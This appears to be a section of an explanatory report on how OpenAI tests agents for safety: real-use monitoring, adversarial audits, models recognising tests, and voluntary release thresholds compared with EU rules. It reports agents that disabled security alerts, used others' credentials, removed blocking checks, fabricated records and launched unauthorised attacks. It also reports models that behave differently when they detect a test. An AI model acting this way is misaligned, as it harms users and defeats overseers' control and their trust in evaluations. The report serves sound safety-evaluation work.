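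Observation covers a much wider range of real work than testing does, and can reveal faults that no tester would have thought to look for. In one case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. Comparing models this way is harder because the users and tasks keep changing. Rare failures also take a long time to appear. If an agent does something seriously wrong in one task in 100,000, OpenAI needs to observe about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, or 600,000 if its monitors miss half of such cases. OpenAI's own researchers also do unusual work, so an agent with a clean record inside the company may still fail in an accountant's office.

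In an adversarial audit, AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. OpenAI's auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. An audit can prove that a failure is possible before it harms anyone, but it can't measure how often the failure will happen in use. An auditor that succeeds on its 5,000th attempt has built on all the earlier ones, so the failure rate for ordinary users could be far lower than one in 5,000. An audit that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because a better auditor might have found one.

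OpenAI turns confirmed audit findings into fixed tests that it can run on every later model. To combine fixed tests with observation, it also has different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. Another model simulates any tool replies. This method makes comparisons fairer and tasks more realistic, although the simulated replies can contain inconsistencies that a model may detect.

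### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Unlike a sepsis score, which can't distinguish test records from those of current patients, a capable language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, for instance because a file looks invented or an obstacle looks planted. It may then do what the tester seems to want.

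Suppose a model recognises a share q of test cases and misbehaves in a of those and b of the others. Its measured failure rate is

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

In real work, which it takes to be real, its failure rate is b. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Test cases recognised (q) | Failures when it recognises the test (a) | Failures otherwise (b) | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
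| Older | 60% | 0.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Newer | 90% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same score as the older GPT-6 Astra but fails three and a half times as often in use. Its system card reports that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This is why thezvi reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That reading goes somewhat too far, because it assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test.

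OpenAI found the opposite in one study. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. A model might ignore a test warning because it treats it as part of a game, so the test exaggerates the danger. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still help OpenAI choose the better of two models, but it was a poor guide to whether either was safe enough to release.

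The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised attacks in a simulation and often seemed to detect that it was in one. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

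OpenAI's remedy is to make tests more realistic and keep comparing their results with behaviour in use. It expects to have to repeat this, because newer models may easily detect tests that earlier models could not distinguish from real use.

### Who decides and who checks

| | Article 15 | OpenAI's release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | The provider at first; regulators and courts can disagree | OpenAI |
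| Who checks before release | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products | OpenAI |
| What others can read | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use | System cards and blog posts |
| What happens on failure | Correction, withdrawal from sale or a fine | OpenAI delays, changes or cancels the release |
| When it applies | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already |

The two arrangements are fairly similar before release, because Article 43 lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses. The main difference comes after release, when a regulator can demand the documents, reject the provider's judgment and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

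OpenAI's leaders have more freedom. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under it, an advisory group recommends safeguards, and the leaders can approve or reject its advice.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements giving some access to four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to a voluntary White House accord. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four good choices but says the deal falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.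 The first assessments cover training and internal use, not decisions to release a model to the public.

OpenAI has legal duties, and it has published a governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its announcement said that its own Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. Authorities have also begun to respond to incidents. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

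### The case for and against voluntary thresholds

Voluntary thresholds can work much faster than law. OpenAI tightened its requirements within four months of its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, while the first of the standards requested by the EU took more than three years to produce. A developer can also set a threshold for a fault that lawmakers don't yet know about, using tests that only it can run on an unreleased model.

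The GPT-6.1 decision is evidence that such a threshold can stop a product even when stopping it hurts the developer. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision.

He nevertheless thinks it negligent to leave the decision to any private company. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and a competitor that is behind has even more reason to release a doubtful one. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. This would remove the conflict of interest, but the trouble with Article 15's standards suggests governments would struggle to find enough technical experts.

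Companies can also change their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies commonly include both conditions for halting development and plans for periodic revision. Revising the policies makes sense while the science is changing, but it also lets a company relax a threshold that has become inconvenient.

One cancelled release is also weak evidence of how strict a threshold is. If a company stops one model in ten, the other nine may have passed easily, or the company may have overlooked their faults. More cancellations may follow. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models may never reach the public, though neither company has announced a general halt.

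Developers could answer part of the criticism by publishing the pass mark before they run the tests. OpenAI might say, for example, that an agent passes only if it exceeds its authorisation in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks on a named version of a test, and then publish the result for every model, including those it doesn't release. Outsiders could then see whether GPT-6.2 had improved on GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI had changed the pass mark. They would still need evidence from actual use, because a model that recognises the test could pass it and do worse outside it.
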